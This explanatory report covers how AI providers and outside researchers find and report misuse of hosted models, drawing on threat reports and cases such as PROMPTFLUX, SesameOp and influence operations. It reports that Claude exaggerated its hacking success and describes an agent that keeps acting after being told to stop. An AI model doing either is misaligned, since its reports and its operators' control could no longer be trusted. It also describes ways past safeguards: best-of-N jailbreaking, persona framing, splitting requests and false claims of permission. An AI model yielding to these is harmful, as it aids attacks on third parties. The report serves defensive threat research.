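# How outside researchers and AI providers report misuse of hosted models to each other

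## What counts as misuse of a hosted model, and who can see it?

A hosted model is an AI model that a company runs on its own servers. Customers don't get a copy of the model but use it over the internet, either through a website or app or by having their own software send requests through a programming interface (an API). The company that runs the model and offers access to it is the provider; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best known. Misuse means using a model for a harmful purpose that the provider's published usage policy forbids, such as breaking into a company's network or writing articles for a chain of fake news sites.

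Evidence of misuse is split between the provider and people outside it. The provider has the attacker's prompts and account details but seldom learns who was harmed. Victims, and the security firms and investigators who help them, have the malware, the phishing emails and the addresses of the attacker's servers, but rarely the prompts. An outsider can help connect this evidence by sending the provider a misuse report, a message that a particular actor is using, or has used, its model to do harm. Providers also publish accounts of what they have found and share some details privately with other companies and governments.

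### What a provider can record

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts models by how much access outsiders have. They range from models that nobody outside the company can use to models that anyone can run on their own computer after downloading the weights, the numbers that training produced. Hosted models lie in between. The public can use them, but every request passes through servers whose operator can keep a record.

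Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists what the company can record about a consumer account: the customer's name, email address, phone number and payment details, the type of device, the IP address, the times of access, and the prompts and outputs. Businesses more often connect through the API. Their software sends an API key with each request. The key is a secret string that identifies the customer's account, and anyone who obtains it can use the account. By default, OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs" of API traffic for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI reasonably needs the logs to protect its services or other people. The logs may hold prompts, responses and the results of classifiers, which are automated filters that score text for signs of abuse. When Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as breaking its policy, the company may keep the text for two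 years and the classifier scores for seven.

These periods matter to outsiders. A security firm might analyze a piece of malware three months after its author wrote it with a model's help. If the provider's filters flagged the prompts at the time, the provider may still be able to read them. If the filters missed them, the prompts may well have been deleted, even though the provider most needs tips about the misuse its filters miss.

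OpenAI can see less of what approved API customers do if they choose Zero Data Retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says that the company does not keep these customers' prompts or responses once it has processed a request, and that its staff cannot review them. Images that may show child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them. OpenAI's existing checks on these customers look at one interaction at a time, so they can miss serious misuse, which often shows only across many interactions. In August 2026 the company previewed an automated system that looks across related requests and gives OpenAI staff only the category and severity of an alert.

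Under a rule in force since June 2026, Anthropic keeps the text of conversations with its most capable models for 30 days on every platform, even for organisations that had arranged for no retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives best-of-N jailbreaking as one reason. In this attack, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through, and a filter that judges each request alone cannot detect the pattern. After the same tip, one provider might therefore have a month of conversations to examine, while another might have only an account name and an alert.

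No such record exists when people run a model on their own hardware. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that a developer that has released a model's weights can no longer monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace misuse to its source. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists a host's powers, including limiting the rate of use, revoking access, updating safeguards and investigating abuse, and points out that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Developers can ship filters with the weights, but according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), a user with access to the model can trivially disable them. A report to the developer might improve its next release, but it cannot stop someone who already has the weights from misusing them.

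*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of request logs and performance measurements from late 2025, notes that production users often use open-weight models through hosted services. In those cases there is still a host, which has customers and usually some records. But several companies may offer the same model, so an outsider who recognises the model still has to work out which company served it.

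### Four problems that people confuse

Whether a customer is misusing a model depends on who they are and what they use it for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an operation that used Anthropic's model Claude to write and rewrite political articles for about 70 invented news sites. The company traced the operation to a French advertising agency. Claude rewrites articles for honest customers every day, and nothing in the software needed repair. Anthropic removed the account, but it had no power over the websites or the more than 300 X accounts that spread the articles. Dealing with those was up to the web hosts and X.

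A safeguard bypass, or jailbreak, is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes hackers who told Gemini, Google's model, that it was a network security expert and then asked it for help finding ways to break into routers. If Google bans the hackers, someone else can still try the same story, so the provider has to retrain the model or add filters, which nobody else can do. A bypass may also work on several companies' models. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the person who found it then has to notify each company separately.

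An ordinary software vulnerability lies in the website, app or API around the model. If a bug let one customer open another's chat history, the provider's engineers would fix it as they would in any web application. The security industry has long handled such cases through coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD), in which the finder reports the problem privately, allows time for a fix and then publishes. The vulnerable software may belong to a company other than the model's provider. Anthropic describes a criminal who planted instructions in another AI company's automated testing system, causing it to reveal the company's API keys for several providers' models. The providers could cancel the keys, but only the company could repair its testing system.

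A model can also cause harm that nobody intended. OpenAI's example is an agent (a model that carries out a task by itself) that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop. The user can shut the agent down, but only the provider can change how the model behaves, and there is no attacker for the provider to trace or ban.

Longpre and colleagues define a "flaw" as any set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. They define an "incident" as a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. Jailbreaks, leaky websites and runaway agents all involve flaws, but customers can misuse a model without one. A provider needs enough detail in a flaw report to reproduce the problem, and enough in a misuse report to find the person responsible. If a thief jailbreaks a model through a stolen API key,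 the provider needs both kinds of report, because it has to cancel the key and fix the bypass.

### Who reports from outside

Threat intelligence researchers, who investigate attackers and their methods, work in different kinds of organizations. Security vendors sell protective software and collect malware from their customers' machines. One of them, ESET, was the first to identify PROMPTSPY, an Android program that sent Gemini a description of the victim's screen and carried out the taps and swipes that came back. Incident responders examine a victim's systems after a break-in; Google owns a large firm of this kind, Mandiant. Social media platforms see fake accounts once the posts are circulating. Academic and civil society investigators often know one subject or region very well. One such project, All Eyes on Wagner, gave Anthropic a tip about a Russian propaganda operation in the Central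 African Republic that led it to an account there. Government teams, such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA, take reports from many kinds of victims.

These people mostly hold indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as a web domain, an IP address or the digital fingerprint of a file, that let other defenders recognise the same attack. A provider may be able to find a domain or an address in its records. An API key inside a piece of malware is much better evidence, because it identifies an account. But cancelling one key would not have stopped PROMPTSPY from using Gemini, because its operators could send it new keys from their own server.

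Without a key, an outsider may not know which provider to tell. Google Threat Intelligence Group examined an attack script that contained an invented severity score and many textbook-style explanations. It concluded with high confidence that the attacker had used an AI model and said it did not believe the model was Gemini, but it did not name another model. Google is unusually well placed to make this judgement because it has both Gemini's records and Mandiant's casework, while most security firms have only the script.

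### Who sees what

The split also depends on how the actor got to the model.

| Route to the model | What the provider sees | What the security firm or victim sees | What neither sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account | Account and payment details, IP address, prompts and outputs | Malware, phishing emails, fake posts, attacker's servers, losses | Planning and work away from the model |
| Stolen API key | Requests under the rightful owner's name | Traces of the attack; the key's owner may notice odd use or a large bill | Often, who is behind the requests |
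| Reseller | The reseller's accounts, which may change often | Traces of the attack, perhaps the reseller's website | Which buyer sent which prompt |
| Cloud platform | Often no prompts; the cloud company holds any logs | Traces of the attack | Often, the prompts |
| Several models | Requests to its own model | The finished malware, article or video | The full sequence of prompts |

A provider eventually loses sight of even an actor with an ordinary account. Anthropic often catches influence operations while their operators are still planning the campaign and writing the material, earlier than a social media company could. It says it loses visibility once the operation is live, and then relies on public reporting, open-source research and data from other platforms to learn whether anyone read the material.

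Stolen keys are worse because the misuse gets traced to the wrong person. According to Anthropic, a thief benefits because the keys can be resold, the owner pays for the computing, and the activity appears under the owner's name. In the spring of 2026, one hacktivist attacked European political parties and media for a month using only stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended with the owners' normal traffic. If a provider had closed those accounts because of an outside tip, it would have punished other victims of the hacktivist. It would instead have to cancel the keys and warn their owners.

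Resellers buy or steal access and sell it on. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a professional trade in which software automatically registers accounts, uses up their free trials and then registers more. Anthropic found a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole their passwords. An investigator who caught one of those customers doing harm and relied on the receipts would have reported it to Anthropic, even though another company's model had handled the requests.

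Cloud platforms resell models legitimately, but they create a similar gap. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from Anthropic and others through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Data retention* explains that in the default mode AWS may keep prompts to prevent abuse, and that the company behind the model does not receive them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that model providers had never seen the prompts for any earlier model on Bedrock. When Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 arrived there in June 2026, customers had to agree to 30 days of retention and to sharing data with Anthropic. AWS says that it shares the prompts and outputs with Anthropic, but Anthropic's help page says that data retained through Bedrock stays in AWS. For most other models on Bedrock, a misuse report sent only to the model's maker reaches a company that does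 not have the logs.

Some actors use more than one model. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. OpenAI could read the prompts, but if another company's model made the videos, that company held the record of them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) repeats that actors may use different models at different stages of their work. When one provider bans such an actor, the other providers keep serving that actor unless they notice the misuse themselves or somebody tells them about it.

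## How is misuse actually found?

Published cases were found in five main ways. In some, a provider's filters or investigators flagged misuse in the provider's own records. In others, an outsider sent a tip, an analyst found an API key or a prompt inside malware, or incident responders came across the misuse on a victim's network. In the rest, the attackers left their logs, or a whole server, where other people could read them. One case can involve several of these. For example, the responders who found the SesameOp backdoor on a victim's network also found an OpenAI key inside it, and then told OpenAI.

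### The provider's own filters and investigators

In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to spread more easily and evade the immune system. The scientists appeared to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. The classifier had blocked every exchange about the work, but Anthropic's investigators kept looking and found a platform serving dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform normally sent requests through a service with zero data retention, which hid their content. Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator returned within days.

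Investigators also use public material. Anthropic's investigators were already studying influence operations in the region when they identified the account of the French advertising agency with the 70 invented news sites. The sites posed as unrelated local newsrooms, but on September 11, 2025 they published almost identical articles within three minutes of one another, and they all ran on shared hosting that led back to one account.

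Some attackers reveal evidence to the provider in their own requests. An Iranian state-sponsored group, TEMP.Zagros, asked Gemini for help with a script that contained the address of the group's control server and an encryption key. According to Google Threat Intelligence Group, this helped Google disrupt the wider campaign. A security firm would normally have had to trace that server from a victim's network. A provider may also see an attack before there are any victims. SiliconANGLE describes an alleged Chinese espionage group that used Gemini to design an automated hacking system. Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets while the group was still trying to build the system.

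*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyzes 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic identified the accounts through a combination of automated safeguards and investigations by its threat intelligence team, but the dataset description does not give a breakdown by method. The researchers summarized what each actor had done, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attack methods, which produced 13,873 observations.

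Most of the 832 actors wanted help preparing attacks. Of these actors, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 65% used it to disguise code or files so that security software would not recognise them. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network. Four in five actors misused Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Guru and colleagues also scored each actor's risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the actor's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible damage. The share of actors with at least a medium score rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using models for riskier work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

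None of this can show how much misuse Anthropic missed. The 832 accounts in the dataset are a subset of those it investigated and banned that year, limited to accounts it knew enough about to map the techniques. The dataset would leave out actors whose requests looked innocent, and probably also those Anthropic banned after a few messages.

That makes even the simple percentages hard to interpret. The low figure for lateral movement could mean that attackers rarely use a model at that stage. But they might also switch to another company's model or to one on their own hardware, or Anthropic might ban most of them before they get that far. Its filters might also be better at detecting malware than someone looking around a network. The risk scores have a similar weakness. Safety classifiers supply part of the damage score, so the misuse they detect best may be more likely both to enter the dataset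 and to score highly.

Estimating how much misuse a provider misses would require cases that someone else found. If security firms found evidence of 50 actors misusing Claude, and Anthropic had already banned 30 of them, Anthropic would seem to catch about 60% of the kind of actor that security firms find. We would still know little about the actors nobody finds.

Anthropic's case studies give some idea of what filters miss. One Iranian actor was building tools to spy on people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten of the openly malicious requests, but was less consistent when the actor split the work into small pieces that looked like ordinary web development. In another case, a studio in China built more than 20 dating apps and used Claude to play the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, about 4,700 invented personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude's instructions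 resembled those for any companion chatbot, and nothing in a conversation showed that customers were paying to talk to what they thought was a human. A suspicious customer or an app store would have had a better chance of noticing the fraud than a filter on the chats. Anthropic does not say how it found the operation.

### Tips from outside

The tip from All Eyes on Wagner, the investigative project, concerned a case of this kind. The operator in the Central African Republic used Claude to write scripts and posts for a local radio station, Radio Lengo Songo, and most of the text looked like an ordinary local journalist's work. All Eyes on Wagner had found that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic says this reporting helped start its internal review and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic could then connect the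 account to forged government documents, files on opposition politicians and contracts that demanded loyalty to Russia.

In a Kenyan case, OpenAI told Anthropic about a repeat offender on OpenAI's platform. Anthropic then looked for fake grassroots campaigning in Kenya and found an account used to generate political posts with Claude in batches of exactly 50. The actor advertised shops the same way, so the format alone would not have been a reliable sign of political manipulation. Anthropic judged that the small campaign never spread beyond its own network of accounts on a single platform, which may be why no outside investigator had exposed it.

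Neither tip came from a government, and no other case in Anthropic's September 2026 report credits a government with the first lead. But governments do publish evidence that can lead to a provider, as happened with some of the first malware to contain prompts.

### Keys and prompts inside malware

Some malware sends requests to a hosted model while it runs on the victim's machine. It needs an API key to do this, and its prompts are often in the program too, so anyone who obtains a copy of the malware may be able to read them.

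Google Threat Intelligence Group found one such program, PROMPTFLUX, in early June 2025. It was experimental and could not yet break into a victim's computer or network. It contained a Gemini API key and a prompt asking Gemini to rewrite the program's code so that antivirus software would not recognise it. Google could look for the account the key belonged to and, because the prompt's wording was fixed, could in principle also search for other customers who had sent it. Google disabled the assets behind the program and used what it learned to improve Gemini and its classifiers.

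In one version, the author wanted Gemini to rewrite the whole program every hour but keep the same key in each new copy. A fingerprint of the file would have been out of date within the hour, but the key would have pointed to the same account until Google disabled it.

Tracing the PROMPTSTEAL malware yielded less useful information. APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used it against Ukraine in June 2025. CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, reported it under the name LAMEHUG. The malware posed as an image generator while it queried a language model for commands to collect documents and details of the computer. This was the first time Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen malware query a language model in a live operation.

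The model was a version of Alibaba's Qwen, but the requests went to Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open models, so Alibaba had no account to close. The access tokens, which work like API keys, were probably stolen, in which case they pointed to other victims. The prompts were good evidence of what the attackers wanted to take but did not help identify them.

Sometimes an analyst can't recover all of the malware's code without the provider's records. In February 2026, Google reported on HONESTCUE, experimental malware that prompts Gemini to generate the code that downloads and runs the next stage of an attack. An analyst with a copy of HONESTCUE can see the prompt but may never see the code Gemini returned. If Google still has the response in its logs, that could be the only surviving copy.

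Embedded keys also go out of date. Operators could supply PROMPTSPY, the Android program, with new keys, so it might be using a different one by the time an analyst examines it. The old key is still worth reporting because it identifies an account the attackers once used. Google has disabled the assets behind PROMPTSPY, according to the security company Secure Blink.

### Incident response at a victim

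SesameOp shows how an investigation can lead from a victim's network to a provider's account. In July 2025 Microsoft's incident response team began investigating a break-in at an unnamed organisation, where the attackers had been inside the network for several months. The team first found web shells, small programs on internal servers that let an intruder run commands. It then found that the attackers had made several of Microsoft's own programming tools load malicious code, which passed commands to the web shells.

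The team searched for other programming tools that were loading unusual code. They found files that could communicate with outside systems, including the backdoor that Microsoft named SesameOp. Its settings contained an OpenAI API key.

The SesameOp malware used OpenAI's Assistants API, a feature for building customised assistants, to exchange messages with the attackers. They left encrypted commands in an OpenAI account, and SesameOp collected the commands, ran them on the victim's machine and posted the encrypted results back to the account. It did not ask a model to do anything, although one component was named "OpenAIAgent". On the victim's network, its traffic would have appeared as connections to OpenAI, which many organisations make every day.

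Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, and the two companies investigated together. OpenAI identified an API key and an account that the attacker had apparently used, and disabled both. A review of the account confirmed that it had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used OpenAI's models or services. Microsoft published its analysis in November 2025.

The review helps explain why the discovery had to start with the victim. A classifier that looks for dangerous questions and answers would have had almost nothing to detect, because the messages were encrypted and no model had replied to them. OpenAI might have noticed odd activity on the account, but Microsoft's analysis gives no sign that it did. Although the attackers had, strictly speaking, misused an account rather than a model, the report still had to go to OpenAI because only OpenAI could disable the key.

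The account may also have contained information that Microsoft could not see from the victim's network. The first time an infected machine made contact, SesameOp created a storage area in the account and labelled it with the machine's name. OpenAI might therefore have been able to list every infected machine, including any at other organisations. Microsoft had a copy of the malware, which contained the key for decrypting commands, so the two companies could perhaps have read any commands still waiting in the account. Microsoft does not say whether they recovered any commands or found other victims. It did publish a search that its customers can run to see which programs on their machines connect to OpenAI.

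SesameOp used the Assistants API as any customer's software might, so OpenAI had no vulnerability to fix. Disabling the key cut off this channel, but the responders still had to clear the web shells and the tampered programming tools from the victim's network.

Responders may also find that an attacker used an AI agent in the break-in itself. CyberInsider summarises a case from Google's September 2026 report, which draws partly on Mandiant's incident response work. The attacker had broken into an organisation's cloud systems and combined an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of ready-made instructions for agents. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026), from Palo Alto Networks' research arm Unit 42, describes campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard hacking tools but left distinct traces of how they operated. Such traces can show a responder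 that an agent was at work, but they probably won't be enough for a provider to find the customer unless they include a key or an account name.

### Logs and servers that attackers leave exposed

In November 2026 Google reported a hacking system it calls exploit_agent. According to Application Security Standards' *Google Finds AI Exploit Framework, Urges Faster Security Response* (2026), Google found it on an exposed staging server, a machine where attackers prepare their tools and keep stolen data. The system watches for security updates to widely used software, works out which weakness each update fixes, then writes and runs an attack on it (Otto, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, 2026). Google believes this was the first cyberattack that AI carried out with no human involved at any stage.

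The server gave Google evidence about both the victims and the attackers. Stolen data pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. Comments in the code were in Russian, which is why Google describes the hackers as Russian-speaking, but it has not named a group or a country. One settings file had instructions to enter API keys there and not in a chat. If the hackers did so and left the file on the server, each key would identify an account that its provider could investigate. Otto does not say whether Google found any keys. The system also used models on the hackers' own hardware, and Google would have no provider to notify about those.

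Attackers' computers can hold even better evidence. Programs such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex keep a log of prompts on the machine where they run. Talos, Cisco's threat research group, collected many of these logs and published a study of them in 2026. The logs show how an actor's story changes over time, which is hard to see from a single request.

One person began by asking a model for help testing a home network's defences against denial-of-service attacks, which knock a system offline by flooding it with traffic. The model built the basic tool. Later messages mentioned Android TVs, and the person apparently controlled nearly 2,000 of them. From then on the model objected, but it had already delivered a working tool. A filter that saw only the opening messages would have had to decide whether the person was really testing a home network, which is a fairly ordinary claim.

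In another set of logs, an operator wanted to send messages to tens of millions of old email addresses to find out which still worked. The model warned that the recipients had never signed up and that the messages were close to phishing. The operator replied that they were former users of a site called Tubely, and the model stopped objecting. Talos checked this claim and found complaints from 2009 to 2011 that Tubely had taken people's address books and sent invitations to everyone in them. The mailing lists also had the names of other companies. The provider would have had the whole conversation in its records, but would not have known that the operator was lying unless somebody looked outside the chat.

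Conversation logs do not always survive. In the case of a French-speaking actor who stole passwords and access keys from vulnerable websites, Talos had the standing instructions the actor had written for an AI assistant, the resulting tools and some of the stolen material, but no conversations. From these it could judge the actor's aims, language and skill, but not what the model had refused to do, if anything.

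Across its cases, Talos found that the models' safeguards gave little protection. Most actors got what they wanted by claiming to own the target or have permission to test it, and this was not specific to one model or platform. When a model refused one actor's request, the actor switched to an uncensored model, which complied. The first model's provider would have seen the refusal and might reasonably have counted it as a success.

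These findings help with the question that Anthropic's 832 accounts leave open, because Talos did not depend on a provider's filters to find its cases. But its sample is also skewed, since it consists of people who left their logs where a security firm could get them, and they may well be more careless than other attackers. Each log could still be very useful to a provider because it gives the exact words of a prompt and often the time. With these, the provider may be able to find the account without a key, if it has not yet deleted its own copy of the prompt.

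### How often do published cases say what exposed the actor?

Anthropic's September 2026 report contains 42 cases, if each of its five biological case studies counts as one. The report states what first led Anthropic to the actor in 14 of the 42 cases.

| Type of misuse | Cases | Source stated | Outside tip | Anthropic's own work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influence operations | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
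| Biology | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Surveillance | 10 | 0 | – | – |
| Cyber operations | 5 | 0 | – | – |
| Copying Claude's abilities into other models | 6 | 0 | – | – |
| Dating fraud | 1 | 0 | – | – |
| Total | 42 | 14 | 2 | 12 |

Providers found six cases for every one that outsiders brought them, but that ratio covers only the 14 cases whose origin is known and can't be applied to all 42. Nine of the 14 origins are known because the chapter on influence operations was meant to explain how Anthropic found each case. The other 28 cases could have started in any way. If none of them began with a tip, outsiders supplied the first lead in 2 of the 42 cases, or about 5%. If all of them did, the figure would be 30 of 42, or about 71%.

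The lack of information about how cases began matters most for cyber operations, because security firms and incident responders have more evidence about these than about almost any other kind of misuse. None of the five cases includes that information.

Even a stated source can be vague. The descriptions of eleven of the twelve cases in the last column mention only internal detections or investigations, and the twelfth case is the chikungunya request that the classifier blocked. An internal investigation might have started with a newspaper article or a tip about a different account. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were especially notable or novel, so they may not resemble the misuse it deals with every day.

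Other providers may find misuse through a different mix of sources. In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group listed Mandiant's incident response work, Gemini and its own research as the sources of its findings. Google therefore gets at least some of its leads from victims. But the list covers the whole report, so readers can't tell from it which source came first in a particular case.

### The same Russian group from two sides

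One of the five cyber cases concerns a Russian espionage group that Microsoft had written about two months earlier. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and says its findings are consistent with public reporting that links the group to Midnight Blizzard, a Russian state hacking group. GTG-20006 broke into at least three companies that run guest Wi-Fi for hotels. It redirected guests' connections to its own servers, where it tried to get them to install malware. It was particularly interested in Ukrainian officials and drone manufacturers. Microsoft described this method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026 under the name CaptiveCrunch.

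Anthropic saw that the group had used AI to research targets, register web domains, send phishing emails and sort hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. It found more than 20 target organisations in the group's plans and operations, including government ministries, embassies and defence companies. A firm investigating the hotel Wi-Fi attacks could not have learned all of this from the hotels' systems. Anthropic mentions Microsoft's report but does not say whether the report helped to find the accounts, or whether the two companies had shared findings before either published.

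They had a practical reason to. The group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, altered and rebuilt it until the products no longer could. Any file fingerprints a security firm published might stop working almost at once. By closing the accounts, Anthropic could interrupt the rebuilding, at least until the group found another account or model.

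## What do the providers' threat reports tell outsiders?

A provider's threat report is usually a set of case studies covering who misused the model, what they wanted from it and what the provider did in response. Most of what the public knows about misuse of hosted models comes from such reports. For example, an outsider has to read both Anthropic's and Microsoft's reports to get the fullest public account of the hotel Wi-Fi attacks. Providers decide which cases to publish and how much detail to give.

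### How the reports developed

The first prominent threat report appeared in February 2024, when Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described five state-linked hacking groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia that had used OpenAI's models. The groups mostly wanted help with routine work such as translation, debugging code and background research, and OpenAI closed their accounts. That May, OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) described groups that had used its models for political propaganda. OpenAI said that its services had not significantly increased the propagandists' audiences. Google Threat Intelligence Group published its own analysis in January 2025, and Anthropic published its first threat report two months later.

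Google has published five editions of its *AI Threat Tracker* since November 2025, two to four months apart. They cover attackers' use of any company's AI, not only Gemini. The September 2026 edition drew on Mandiant's casework, Google's tracking of known attackers and activity that Google's own defences detected. CyberInsider summarises one case from it, in which a criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large operation for stealing login details in under six hours. According to iAfrica's *Google warns of rising AI use by state-backed hackers in late 2025*, Google made the technical indicators for its February 2026 edition available to registered users, so anyone who read only the public page would have missed them.

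OpenAI has moved to shorter reports. Its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), has eight case studies, mostly of scams and influence operations. In June, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covered two operations. In August, *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covered one, a supposed community of experts in Israel that promoted a "sovereignty" index favourable to Russia. The newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026), describes two operations. In one, Russians ran a fake research centre in Latin America, and in the other, Iranians got nearly 100 articles published under the names of invented journalists. These four reports give security firms little information about malware.

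Microsoft tends to write about one attack at a time, as it did with SesameOp and CaptiveCrunch, and to start from the victims' side. Other large providers publish much less. xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba do not appear to have a regular report on misuse of their models, and Meta's past threat reports were mainly about fake accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Outsiders can't infer from this lack of reporting how often people misuse those companies' models. The PROMPTSTEAL malware, for instance, used Alibaba's Qwen.

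### What the reports include

Because Google's reports mix misuse of Gemini with attacks that used other models, the table compares publications from the other three companies.

| | Anthropic, September 2026 | OpenAI, June 2026 | Microsoft on SesameOp, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | December 2025 to August 2026 | No overall dates; some activity from late 2025 | Investigation began in July 2025 |
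| Harm areas | Cyber operations, influence, surveillance, fraud, biology, conventional weapons, copying Claude's abilities | Influence | Cyber operations |
| Choice of cases | The "most notable and novel" | Two China-linked campaigns about US technology policy | One unusual backdoor from an incident response case |
| Indicators of compromise | In many cases, but uneven | Screenshots and a few account names, no list | Analysis of the malware and a search that customers can run |
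| Whom the company told | Authorities and industry partners "where appropriate"; victims in at least one case | Does not say | OpenAI |
| Model's contribution | Described as "uplift", with no common measure | No estimate; rates the audience reached | None, since the malware did not query a model |
| Total numbers | No overall total; account numbers for some cases | None | One key and one account |

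Microsoft's analysis covers the least misuse but is the easiest to check, because another victim can look for the same malware. OpenAI's June report includes screenshots of the posts on X, but only OpenAI can confirm that ChatGPT wrote them. Anthropic covers far more misuse than either company, and most of its evidence is in its own records.

### Labels for actors, and "uplift"

Anthropic gives many of the actors in its reports a label such as GTG-20006, where GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its internal name for an actor it has seen abusing AI. Readers can use these labels to follow an actor from one Anthropic report to the next, but the labels are less useful for connecting that actor to other research, because security companies have their own names for the same groups. Google, for example, uses UNC6508 for a China-linked group that spied on research institutions in North America,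 according to SecurityWeek.

A threat report is more useful when it also gives the names that other organizations use for the same group. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) says that one cluster of ChatGPT accounts overlapped with groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity call UNK_DROPPITCH and UTA0388. In at least one case, a ChatGPT account was registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A firm already tracking either group could add these findings to its records. Anthropic also links GTG-20006 to Midnight Blizzard, but it gives no outside name for GTG-10007, a Chinese espionage operation.

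Uplift is Anthropic's word for how much more harm an actor causes with AI than without it. Anthropic judges it by speed, scale and depth, but can observe only what the actor did with Claude, so it has to guess what the same actor would have managed without AI. The guess is fairly easy for a single consultant in Mali who used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards, because that work would ordinarily take a team of engineers. It is much harder for a skilled criminal group that was already breaking into companies before it had AI.

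Anthropic and OpenAI both rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which ranks them by how far their content spread. The scale runs from Category One, for content that stayed within one community on one platform, to Category Six. Anthropic rated eight of its nine influence cases. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two, three in Category Three and one, the Central African radio operation, in Category Four.

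These ratings measure the reach of the whole operation, which can have little to do with the model. OpenAI put the Russian operation in Latin America in Category Five, the highest rating it had given to any operation it disrupted. Yet *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators use its models to create campaign material. They mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to an unknown superior. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) adds that much of the fake centre's published work seemed to be original research by local staff who did not know they were working for Russians. The French advertising agency, by contrast, published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages with Claude's help, but its operation was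 rated only Category Two.

### The dispute over Anthropic's November 2025 report

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a suspected Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. The figures that drew the most attention, repeated in MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026*, were that AI agents performed 80% to 90% of the campaign and that people stepped in at four to six critical points in each hacking attempt. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated its success, for instance by claiming to have obtained passwords that turned out not to work.

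Many security researchers were unconvinced. The report contained few technical details and no indicators of compromise, so nobody could search a network for signs of the group. It also named no victims who might have confirmed the story. Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, thought existing security products would probably detect the open-source tools the attackers had used, and suspected that Anthropic had left out the indicators to avoid being called out on this. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe attackers could get models to do things that nobody else could. A researcher who writes as djnn complained that the report lacked the evidence threat intelligence reports normally provide.

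Beaumont's doubt that defenders needed to do anything new could be justified even if the report was entirely accurate, whereas Tentler doubted that the AI had worked as well as Anthropic described. Indicators would have helped to test Beaumont's guess about the tools, but they would have been little help in testing Tentler's doubt, because an IP address or a file cannot show whether a person or an agent was giving the commands.

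The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what Anthropic counted. If an agent sends thousands of requests while a person makes six decisions, the AI's share of the actions is well over 99%, even though the person may have made every important decision.

A provider can have good reasons to hold details back. Naming a server while an investigation is under way alerts the attackers, who can then abandon it. Victims may not want the public to know that someone broke into their systems, and printing the prompts that got past Claude's safeguards would help other people do the same. These reasons seem strongest for the prompts and the victims' names. They are weaker for old servers and malware, particularly once the provider has banned the accounts and the attackers know that it has noticed them. Even then, publishing a list of servers could show the attackers which ones the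 provider saw.

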